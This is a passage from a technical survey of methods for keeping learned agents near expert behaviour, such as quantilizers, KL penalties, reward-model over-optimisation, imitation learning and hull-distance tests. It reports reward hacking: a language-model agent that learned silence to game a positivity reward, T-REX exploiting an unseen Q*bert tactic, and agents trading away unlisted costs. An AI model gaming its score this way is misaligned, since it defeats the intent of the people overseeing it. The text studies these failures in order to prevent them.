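MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose a car's brakes overheat only if it brakes late on two bends in a row, and the base policy brakes late on each with probability 0.001, independently. The brakes then overheat once in a million drives. An agent that quantilizes separately on each bend with q = 0.01 could brake late one time in ten on each, so the brakes could overheat once in 100 drives, which is 10,000 times the original risk instead of 100 times. If the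 harm on each bend adds to the total, the cap of 100 still holds. Otherwise, the developers can quantilize whole drives, but the agent then has to find good drives by sampling complete ones.

### The link to partial frontiers

The expected score of best-of-n is the expected highest score among n random draws from the base policy, so it has the form of the previous section's order-m frontier with m = n. The quantilizer's cut-off is the score that a share 1 − q of the base policy's actions do not exceed, so it has the form of that section's order-α frontier with α = 1 − q.

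The methods differ in what they condition on. A partial frontier at the crest also counts drivers who were slow because they could see less road, which makes it too cautious. Best-of-n avoids this by sampling only from what the base policy would do in the present situation. But if no expert ever faced exactly this situation, the base policy has to generalise from similar ones and may do so badly.

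An order-α limit keeps the agent below the cut-off, whereas a quantilizer keeps it at or above the cut-off. Suppose again that one of the 200 drivers on the bend did 105 km/h, above the safe limit of 99, and that the base policy replays the recorded drives at random. With α = 0.95, the order-α limit excludes that drive. With speed as the score and q = 0.05, the quantilizer picks among the ten fastest drives, so it drives at 105 km/h one time in ten, 20 times as often as the base policy. Best-of-20 drives at that speed about 9.5 per cent of the time.

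Developers could combine the two by discarding the six fastest drives and choosing at random among the next ten fastest. This would exclude the drive at 105 km/h, and no drive would be more than 20 times as likely as before. Excluding the fastest drives protects against dangers that come with high speed, and the cap limits the risk from dangers that can't be detected from speed.

### Kullback–Leibler penalties

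Developers of language models, which generate text, commonly use a softer limit. They train the model to earn a high score while subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The penalty is proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

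Here π is the new policy and π₀ the base policy. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under π to its probability under π₀, averaged over the actions π takes. It is measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. A quantilizer raises the probability of every action it might take by the same factor, 1/q, so its divergence is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats when q is 0.01. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats when n is 100.

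Because the KL divergence is an average, limiting it does not cap the probability ratio for any single outcome. Under a limit of 4.6 nats, an outcome with a base probability of 0.01 per cent can rise to 57 per cent. A quantilizer with the same divergence keeps that outcome's probability to at most 1 per cent.

A KL limit rules out actions that the base policy never takes, because taking one with any positive probability makes the divergence infinite. Some other measures, such as *total variation distance*, lack this property. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others, so a limit of 0.01 would let the agent move 1 per cent of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even if no expert would take it.

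### When the base policy is only an imitation

This protection requires the base policy to give zero probability to actions experts would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a learned imitator cannot be relied on to do this. Suppose no expert would ever accelerate towards a stopped lorry. An imitator trained on a finite number of drives cannot rule this out and might give it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The agent can then make it certain while diverging from the imitator by log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, although its divergence from the experts is infinite.

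Better training does not necessarily help, because it reduces the divergence in the other direction, KL(experts‖imitator). That divergence is large when the imitator neglects something experts do, but it can be tiny even when the imitator occasionally does something experts never do.

Cohen and colleagues develop the argument for an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the recordings and gives shorter programs more weight. For a program that predicts the experts well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts actions that pursue the agent's reward. Both programs fit the recordings equally well. If the second is 20 bits longer, the imitator still gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight. When the event happens, the agent can therefore switch to pursuing reward with a one-off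 increase of about 14 nats in its divergence from the imitator. The imitator then assigns this behaviour a high probability, so continuing it adds little further divergence.

This matters if behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward is dangerous, as Cohen and his co-authors expect for very capable agents with imperfect rewards. Their bound on the penalty for switching does not depend directly on the number of demonstrations. More data affects the bound only by making the simplest event that has not yet happened more complex, and they prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

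They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a chat and earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Mixtral was both the base policy and the student. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a chat of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. It used much of its budget to start this pattern and little to continue it. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently.

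Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the base policy's better in 89 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85 per cent of those with the 10-nat agents. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often, so the agent had probably departed from human behaviour by more than its budget. But silence is a mild failure, and the experiment did not test whether the best-rewarded behaviour is generally simple. The researchers say the model and the training were too weak to confirm the theory directly.

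The objection also applies to quantilizers, but the cap on each action partly answers it. If the imitator gives a forbidden act a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. A KL budget of 10 nats would let the act's probability rise to about 76 per cent. The cap does not help if the imitator gives the act a probability of 1 in 100, because the quantilizer might then take it every time.

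### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and his co-authors propose a more pessimistic base policy. It keeps every reasonably probable model of the experts and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose two models remain for a driver approaching the lorry:

| Action | First model | Second model | Average | Pessimistic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
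| Coast | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Accelerate | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

An ordinary imitator that weighted the models equally would accelerate 5 per cent of the time, but the pessimistic imitator never does. Its action probabilities add up to only 80 per cent, and it asks a human for help the rest of the time. If one of the remaining models is correct, the pessimistic imitator is no more likely than the experts to take any given action. Any agent within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is then also within the same budget of the experts.

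The method comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which proves that such an imitator approaches the demonstrator's behaviour with limited querying. The cubed probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite, so requests become rare, though their total can still be large. For example, a probability that falls like t^(−0.4), where t is the number of steps so far, meets this condition and leads to about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

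Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and his co-authors had no practical approximation to test. Several separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend this approach where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent can surpass people.

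### When the score is wrong

Even with a good base policy, the agent may be choosing actions by a flawed score. *Over-optimisation* occurs when this proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised language models against these proxies.

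If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-n followed

R = d (a − b d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. If the peak is at 4 nats, the entire gain is gone at 16 nats. Gao and his co-authors chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then checked it up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

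In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the true score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation even in methods that train no separate reward model.

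The cap on costs helps explain why large n is risky. The proxy's squared error is itself a cost, so best-of-n can multiply its average by up to n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the true reward lost, compared with a good policy, is at most of the order of

C/n + √n · ε

Here ε is the proxy's typical error under the base policy. C is the *coverage coefficient*, the average ratio of the good policy's probabilities to the base policy's, so it is large when the base policy rarely produces what the good policy does. Drawing more candidates reduces the first term and increases the second. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, then, ignoring constants, the second term is 0.1 with 100 candidates and 0.9 with 8,192.

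### Penalties based on coverage

Huang and her co-authors replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the average probability ratio instead of its logarithm and so penalizes high ratios much more heavily. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, a KL penalty can allow a ratio of up to about 22,000, while the chi-squared penalty keeps it to about 10. Drawing more candidates then no longer increases the risk, because the penalty, not the number of candidates, determines how far the agent departs from the base policy.

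They tested the method on a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 candidate answers per question. The table shows how much accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed relative to the base policy.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
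| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The difference was clear only with OASST, the smallest reward model. The comparison also favoured the new method, because Huang and her co-authors used the best penalty weight for each case but kept n fixed at 8,192.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n. They measure success by *win rate*, how often a response is better than one from the base policy. By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly as good as any method. To prevent over-optimisation at large n, they penalise a policy wherever its probability for a response exceeds M times the base policy's. The optimal policy then picks at random from the top 1/M of responses, so it is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With M = 100 and 10,000 candidates, the agent would choose at random among the best 100.

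Win rate is a poor measure of safety, however, because it doesn't measure how bad a bad response is. If an agent replaces 1 per cent of its responses with disastrous ones, its win rate falls by at most one percentage point. Best-of-n can therefore be nearly optimal by this measure and still be too dangerous to use in a vehicle.

Caps on a whole distribution also treat all unusual responses alike, including good ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower each response's score according to how unusual it looks. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unlike those the reward model scores reliably, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the error.

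On GSM8K, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it was still 81.1 per cent at 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, which the small network had not seen in training, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. Accuracy was 11.0 per cent with the penalty, but 22.1 per cent when the reward model was ignored and the most typical response was chosen. When a score is this unreliable, an agent may do better to stay close to typical behaviour than to try to improve on it.

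### How feedback changes the budget

Gao and his co-authors found that more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL budget, N the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward grows roughly like

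√min(K, log(pN))

The budget should therefore grow like log(pN), so ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. The agent misses possible improvements with a smaller budget and risks over-optimising with a larger one.

The proof assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others', but a similar pattern appeared with real language models. Aouad and his co-authors used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

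Developers can also choose which responses to label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has them choose responses that cover the range of policies between one optimised for the true reward and one optimised for the reward model. On the bend, this would mean asking experts to judge more of the unusually fast drives, which the agent is likely to favour, and fewer of the ordinary ones.

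## How agents come to outperform their demonstrators

An agent can outperform its experts even under a tight limit on how far it may depart from their behaviour. If experts make occasional mistakes, an agent that copies only their usual behaviour can score higher than all of them without doing anything new. Other agents score higher by going outside the range of observed expert behaviour, which is riskier. The score alone does not show which has happened.

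### Averaging out errors

Suppose three chess players each meet three kinds of position equally often, and every position has four legal moves, one of which is best. Each player has mastered a different kind of position, where they always find the best move, and moves at random in the other two. Each player therefore finds the best move (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3, or 50 per cent, of the time. A perfect imitator, which plays every move as often as the three players do on average, also finds the best move half of the time.

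*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such an imitator never beats the best expert if all the experts face the same situations equally often, because its expected reward is then the average of theirs.

But in every position the best move now has a probability of 50 per cent, and the other three have about 17 per cent each. Developers can use this by sampling at a low *temperature* τ, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move's probability rises to 75 per cent. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always plays the best move, as if the three players had voted.

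Zhang and his co-authors tested whether models can outperform their demonstrators, using games from the chess website Lichess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games by players below a maximum rating. The models received the moves as text, without the board or the rules. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

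Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, moves varied less in the data with the higher cap, so a vote had fewer individual errors to remove. The explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it. Where low temperature helped, much of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

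Newer chess models are stronger, but they do not necessarily surpass the players they learned from. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a model that also learned only by prediction and reached a rating of 1837. It scored 89 per cent against Zhang and colleagues' model with the 1500 cap. This large gap is unsurprising, because the older model was not trained on games by stronger players.

At low temperature, an agent favours actions that experts often take in the same situation, so each action stays within the behaviour set, but a whole run may fall outside it. For example, if the most probable move has a probability of 50 per cent at each of 40 turns, a player sampling at a temperature of 1 would choose it every time in only about one in a trillion games.

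An agent that follows the majority of experts can be unsafe even if every expert was safe. Suppose a car's brakes overheat when it brakes late on three bends in a row. Each of three experts brakes early on a different bend and late on the other two. On every bend, two of the three brake late, so an agent that follows the majority brakes late on all three and overheats its brakes. An agent that also observes its brake temperature could avoid this by copying the one expert who also braked late on the first two bends, since that expert braked early on the third.

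On the 250-metre bend, averaging makes the agent more cautious than the fastest expert. If most experts drive at about 55 km/h, the agent will too, although the fastest reached 66 km/h. It may steer more steadily than any of them, but it will keep the same safety margin they all keep, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between experts.

### Choosing among experts and combining them

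An imitator can also outperform experts because they do not all face the same situations. Suppose driver A supplies 90 per cent of the recordings made in snow and driver B the rest, with the shares reversed in fog. Each handles their usual weather correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other kind 50 per cent of the time. If snow and fog are equally common in the test, each driver averages 70 per cent. A plain imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 handles snow correctly 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86 per cent, of the time, and does equally well in fog.

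In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *skill selection* and the averaging of errors *skill denoising*. They prove that, with two experts, selection can work only if the expert who supplies more of the data in a situation also tends to be the better one there. If people mostly talk about what they do not understand, selection makes the imitator worse.

They tested both effects with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each had 20 per cent of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. In the test of selection, the experts could share misconceptions but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model was almost always right, even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

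*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess system that combines models tuned on the games of individual masters and learns which model to use in each position. The system scored up to 3 points higher against Stockfish than averaging the models' parameters did, but this result does not compare the system with the masters it learned from.

Selection needs no new actions, since some expert has shown each one in a similar situation. *Skill generalization*, the third effect that Abreu and colleagues describe, combines what different experts know to reach an answer that none of them knows. For example, one expert may know in which town a fictional person was born, and another in which country the town lies, while nobody knows both. When the model had to name the country, it was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing rules. Its accuracy rose to more than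 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step.

No expert could have given these answers, although each of the two facts came from an expert. Unlike true facts, which combine into a true answer, safe actions may be unsafe when combined. For example, an agent that has learned overtaking from one driver and crossing narrow bridges from another might overtake on a narrow bridge.

### Inferring the goal and pursuing it further

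An agent can also work out what its demonstrators were trying to achieve and then do it better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced an early method of this kind, called T-REX. It needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network learns a reward for each state so that better runs have higher total rewards. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for two runs, the probability that B ranks above A is

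P(B above A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

T-REX trains a reward network to make the recorded rankings of demonstrations as probable as possible, and a reinforcement learning agent then maximises the learned reward. The reward only has to account for why some demonstrations are better than others, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, which leaves the agent little room to improve on them.

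Brown and his co-authors tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from agents at different stages of training. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the games. The table gives some of the scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The demonstrations were deliberately weak, and the scores come from the best of three training runs, so the table makes the method look better than it is. With recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three of five games. When crowdworkers ranked the runs, they got 12 to 37 per cent of the pairwise comparisons wrong, but the agent still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

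In Q*bert, the agent clearly left the hull of observed behaviour when it found that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy over the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in no demonstration. The learned reward predicted the true score poorly for runs better than the demonstrations, so the agent's success was partly luck.

The same kind of error caused problems in other tasks. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Hero, the agent scored nothing, although the demonstrations averaged 6,742. The learned reward matched the true reward less closely for a simulated four-legged robot than for two other robots, and in one test with the four-legged robot the agent did worse than the best demonstration.

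Developers might rank drives around the bend at 50, 55, 60 and 66 km/h, with the fastest as the best. A reward that rises with speed without limit fits this ranking, and so does one that is identical up to 66 km/h, keeps rising until 99 km/h and then falls steeply. Both give every recorded ranking the same probability, so no amount of training on these drives can distinguish them. An agent that maximises the unlimited reward will drive as fast as the car can go, an extreme form of the over-optimisation described earlier.

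Rankings of safe drives show which changes improve driving but not how far the improvement continues. Developers could use the learned reward to choose among behaviours and set the limit separately, with either a convex hull, as in CoCoRL, or a cap on how far the agent may depart from the base policy.

### Beating a demonstration on every cost

A single reward requires the agent to know how much the demonstrators value one thing relative to another, such as time relative to comfort. An agent can avoid this problem by doing better on both. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, use this idea to train agents. One run *Pareto dominates* another if none of its costs is higher. *Subdominance* measures how far a run ξ is from dominating a demonstration ξ̃ by a chosen margin:

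subdom(ξ, ξ̃) = Σ_k max(0, α_k [f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)] + 1)

Here f_k is the k-th cost, and the positive number α_k sets the margin. The k-th term is zero only if the agent's cost is at least 1/α_k lower than the demonstrator's.

Suppose a driver takes 12 seconds to cover 200 m of the bend and steers unevenly, so sideways acceleration peaks at 1.5 m/s². The developers want the agent to improve on this by 0.5 seconds and 0.2 m/s², so the values of α are 2 and 5. One agent takes 11 seconds and peaks at 1.2 m/s² by following a gentler curve. Both terms are zero, so its subdominance is too. A second agent takes 10 seconds but peaks at 1.6 m/s². Its subdominance is 5 × 0.1 + 1, or 1.5, because the time it saves does not offset the higher acceleration.

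If a driver gives each cost f_k a weight w_k of zero or more, the total cost of a run is Σ w_k f_k. Both of the 11-second agent's costs are lower than the driver's, so its total cannot be higher under any such weights. The second agent would please a driver in a hurry, but a driver who cares only about comfort would reject it.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) connects this to *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's idea that people often settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best one. The paper assumes that every demonstrator has an unknown limit on total cost and that the demonstration stayed below it. A run that dominates the demonstration then stays below that limit too. The weights and limits can differ between demonstrators and change as a driver gets tired. The argument still holds if a driver's dislike of a cost grows faster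 or slower than the cost itself, as long as more of it is never better.

Usually no run can dominate every demonstration, so the agent minimises its average subdominance. Poor demonstrations are easy to beat by the full margin, and once beaten by that margin they add nothing to the average, so the good ones have more influence on what the agent learns. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on recordings of 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target. Their method dominated 78 per cent of the held-out demonstrations, compared with 50 per cent for a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. Removing the slowest demonstrations from the training data raised the standard method's score to at most 72 per cent.

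They also predict such results from the share of demonstrations that still limit the agent at the end of training because it has not beaten them by more than the margin. If 40 of 200 independent demonstrations still do, the agent should on average dominate at least 80 per cent of new ones.

Shah and colleagues used subdominance as a training signal for reinforcement learning and compared it with other methods on five simulated control tasks, each with 100 imperfect demonstrations. One of these methods, GAIL, trains an agent until a classifier can no longer distinguish it from the demonstrators. The table shows how often each agent dominated held-out demonstrations, divided by how often a randomly chosen demonstration did. It also gives the average reward per run (the return), which the agents did not see during training.

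| Task | Dominance, T-REX | Dominance, GAIL | Dominance, subdominance | Return, demonstrations | Return, T-REX | Return, GAIL | Return, subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.04 | 2.24 | 2.64 | 116 | 199 | 200 | 198 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 0 | 0 | 1.03 | 113 | −171 | 256 | 268 |
| Hopping robot | 0 | 6.40 | 1.63 | 858 | 1,335 | 601 | 1,470 |
| Running robot | 0 | 3.99 | 1.93 | 686 | 1,017 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
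| Walking robot | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 891 | 20 | 489 | 1,688 |

Of the three methods, only subdominance beat the average demonstration in every task on both measures. It was also the only one with a higher average return than human players on the landing task, at 193 against 173, while T-REX scored −569. But a dominance ratio does not measure how often an agent is certain to be acceptable. If a random demonstration dominates another 10 per cent of the time, an agent with a ratio of 1.63 dominates only about 16 per cent of demonstrations.

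### A cost that nobody listed

The guarantee covers only the costs that developers list. Suppose the agent that takes 11 seconds follows its gentler curve by cutting towards the inside of the bend. The driver stayed 1 m from the inner edge of the lane, where there may be cyclists, but the agent leaves only 0.2 m. If one second and 1 m/s² each count as 1 unit to the driver, the agent's listed costs are 1.3 units lower than the driver's. But the agent also leaves 0.8 m less clearance, so it is worse overall if the driver values clearance at more than about 1.6 units per metre, even though its subdominance is zero.

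Training makes this more likely, because the agent can lower its listed costs by giving up anything the developers left out. If travel time were the only listed cost, the agent would speed up to beat even a driver who took the bend at 105 km/h. Every other driver would already be slower than the agent by more than the margin, so none of them would limit its speed.

Shah and colleagues' results contain similar cases. T-REX balanced the pole almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators did. In the landing task, one version of their own method learned its costs from demonstrations labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It dominated held-out demonstrations on the original costs 2.24 times as often as a random demonstration did, but its average return was −269, lower than the worst demonstration's −196. Both figures are averages, so they do not prove that the same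 runs did well on one measure and badly on the other, but they show how far the two measures can diverge.

A quantilizer avoids this gap because its cap applies to every kind of harm, listed or not. Developers could use subdominance to decide which improvements to pursue and a cap to limit harms they have not listed.

Listing more costs helps too, but it makes dominance rarer. If costs are independent and vary continuously, one random expert dominates another with probability 1/2 for one cost, 1/4 for two and about 1/1,000 for ten. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) also note in *Superhuman Fairness* that often neither of two human decisions dominates the other. With a long list of costs, the agent may find no run that dominates many demonstrations, so the guarantee covers few demonstrators.

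Like free disposability, dominance makes no sense for quantities where neither more nor less is always better, such as position across the lane, so developers have to convert these into costs first.

### Dominance and the free disposal hull

The free disposal hull (FDH) relies on the same ordering, since it counts anything worse than an observed result as attainable. If time and acceleration are treated as inputs, the driver's result of 12 seconds and 1.5 m/s² shows that any result with at least that much of both is attainable. The agent's 11-second result is outside this hull because no driver has shown that such a good result is possible. Once the agent has driven the bend this way, its own drive shows that it is.

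Judging safety requires the opposite region, as with CoCoRL's harmful features. If the driver's run was acceptable and both costs only do harm, every run with no more of either cost is also acceptable. The 11-second agent is in this region. So an agent can leave the hull of attainable results and remain in the acceptable region, provided the list of costs is complete.

The second agent, with 10 seconds and 1.6 m/s², is in neither region. It beat the driver only on time, so it is outside the FDH hull but does not dominate the driver. As the number of costs grows, most agents will be in this position, just as few of the American banks beat another on every variable. An agent outside the FDH hull has usually made a different trade-off from the experts, and whether the experts would accept it depends on how they weight the costs.

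The two methods also treat a single extreme demonstration differently. One driver who took the bend at 105 km/h can set the edge of the FDH hull alone, but has only 1/200 of the weight in the average subdominance over 200 drivers. If the developers have listed sideways acceleration, trying to match that driver's time makes the agent worse relative to the calmer drivers, so the other 199 will usually outweigh the reckless one.

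## Measuring how far an agent has gone

An agent that outscores its experts may still be within the range of their behaviour. Developers can check by measuring its distance from the experts' hull. At the blind crest, the agent that drove at 47 km/h with 30 m of clear road was 6.8 per cent beyond the DEA limit of 44 km/h. This figure means little unless the developers also know how far new experts usually fall outside a hull built from earlier ones.

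### Comparing the agent with held-out experts

Four drivers are too few for this comparison, so suppose the developers have recordings of 200 drivers at the crest. They can then proceed as follows.

1. They choose the features and the measure of distance before looking at the agent's behaviour.
2. They split the drivers at random, building the hull from 101 of them and holding out the other 99. The agent's own runs stay out of the hull, since a hull that contained them would always contain the agent.
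3. They compute the agent's distance from this hull.
4. They compute each held-out driver's distance from the same hull.
5. They count the held-out drivers who are at least as far out as the agent, and calculate

p = (1 + number at least as far out) / (1 + number held out)

If 2 of the 99 held-out drivers are at least as far out as the agent, p is 3/100, because the agent itself is included in both the numerator and the denominator.

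The test assumes that, if the agent behaves like an expert, its run and the 99 held-out runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the labels on the 100 runs would not change the probability of the data. The agent is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 3 per cent chance of being among the three furthest out. This calculation requires no assumption about how experts are spread across the behaviour set, and no correction for the shortfall, because the agent and the held-out drivers are measured against the same hull.

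Exchangeability can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. With 10 m of clear road, the hull of the original four drivers allowed only 20 km/h, although 28 km/h was safe, so an ordinary driver could easily be far outside it. If the developers test the agent mostly at 10 m and the held-out drivers mostly had 40 m, a small p may reflect the difference in clear road rather than the agent's behaviour. The agent and the drivers should therefore face the same mix of situations. All the recordings from one driver should also be on the same side of the split, and the developers must not test only the agent's most extreme run.

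The number of held-out drivers limits how small p can be. With 19 held out, p cannot fall below 1/20. Holding out more drivers leaves fewer for building the hull, which makes the test less sensitive but still valid.

The developers can learn little from a single run of an agent that usually drives like an expert but occasionally does something extreme. They could instead record 1,000 runs and count those further out than all 99 held-out drivers. For a perfect imitator, the expected share is 1 per cent. Its long-run share depends on which drivers the developers held out, but the probability that it exceeds 5 per cent is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6 per cent.

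### When the linear program has no solution

A linear program can check whether a point is inside a convex hull by searching for DEA-style weights that blend the recorded points exactly into the new one. If no such weights exist, the point is outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) points out that this check is quick even when finding all the corners and faces of the hull is impractical, so developers can use it with the forty features that would make CoCoRL's exact hull unmanageable.

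The program for the output distance can also have no solution. Suppose the agent drives at 20 km/h with 8 m of clear road, and every driver in the hull had at least 10 m. No blend of drivers has 8 m or less, so the program has no solution at any speed. Dropping such runs would discard some of the most unusual ones. For the rank test, the developers can instead treat the agent, and any held-out driver whose program has no solution, as infinitely far out. If this applies to 4 of the 99 held-out drivers, p is 5/100.

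Another solution is to measure in a direction that always leads back to the hull. The *hyperbolic distance* in Simar and Wilson's survey does this by changing inputs and outputs together. For a point outside the hull, it is the smallest γ that brings the point inside when we multiply the clear road by γ and divide the speed by γ. For the agent with 8 m of clear road, γ is 1.25, which takes it to 10 m and 16 km/h. For the agent that drove at 47 km/h with 30 m, γ is only 1.04.

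### Novelty is not harm

By this measure, the slow agent has gone much further beyond the experts than the fast one. Yet it is safer, because it needs 5.1 m to stop and has 8 m available, while the fast agent needs 28.4 m and has 30 m. Distance from the hull measures how new a behaviour is, and a new behaviour may be dangerous, harmless or better than anything the experts did.

An agent can also be dangerous while staying within observed behaviour. If the hull contains the reckless driver who approached at 60 km/h with 15 m of clear road, an agent that copies this driver is at distance zero from the hull. A large p is therefore not evidence that the agent is safe.

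Distance is still useful for deciding what to check. The developers have at least some evidence from experts about runs inside the hull, provided that their assumptions hold, but they need other evidence for runs outside it, such as how much room is left when the car stops. If they can inspect only 50 of 1,000 runs closely, it is sensible to choose mostly the runs furthest outside the hull, plus a few ordinary ones in case the experts were unsafe.

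### Comparing successive agents

A newer version of an agent may improve on the old one in two ways. Its ordinary runs may come closer to the old version's best runs, or its best runs may go beyond them. Economists use the *Malmquist productivity index* to separate these two effects in firms.

Let D₁ and D₂ be the output distances from the frontiers of periods 1 and 2, and let a firm move from point z₁ to point z₂. The index is

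M = √[ D₁(z₂)/D₁(z₁) × D₂(z₂)/D₂(z₁) ]

Each ratio compares the firm's two positions against one frontier, and the square root averages the two comparisons. A value above 1 means that productivity rose. The index splits into two factors:

M = D₂(z₂)/D₁(z₁) × √[ D₁(z₂)/D₂(z₂) × D₁(z₁)/D₂(z₁) ]

The first factor measures catching up, because it compares the firm's distance from the current frontier in each period. The second measures how far the frontier moved.

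For example, suppose the developers test many cars with each version at the crest, always with 30 m of clear road. With version 1, a typical car drives at 40 km/h and the fastest at 44. With version 2, the typical speed rises to 44, so M is 1.1. If the fastest car still drives at 44, the first factor is 1.1 and the second is 1, so the typical car has only caught up. If the fastest car drives at 48.4, the factors are 1 and 1.1, and the whole gain comes from the frontier moving. The average speed doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters for safety because a car driving at 48.4 km/h needs 30.1 m to stop, which is more than the clear road available.

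The index tracks change between versions, so developers would still need the experts' hull as a fixed reference for measuring total change. Ten versions that each move the frontier by 2 per cent move it by 22 per cent in total, although each step is small.

Each observed frontier also has its own shortfall. If the developers record ten times as many runs of version 2, its observed frontier will probably lie further out even if the two versions behave identically. Simar and Wilson note that many studies of firms report the index without a measure of uncertainty, although subsampling can now provide confidence intervals. They prefer hyperbolic distances for the index because parts of it can be undefined when only inputs or only outputs change.

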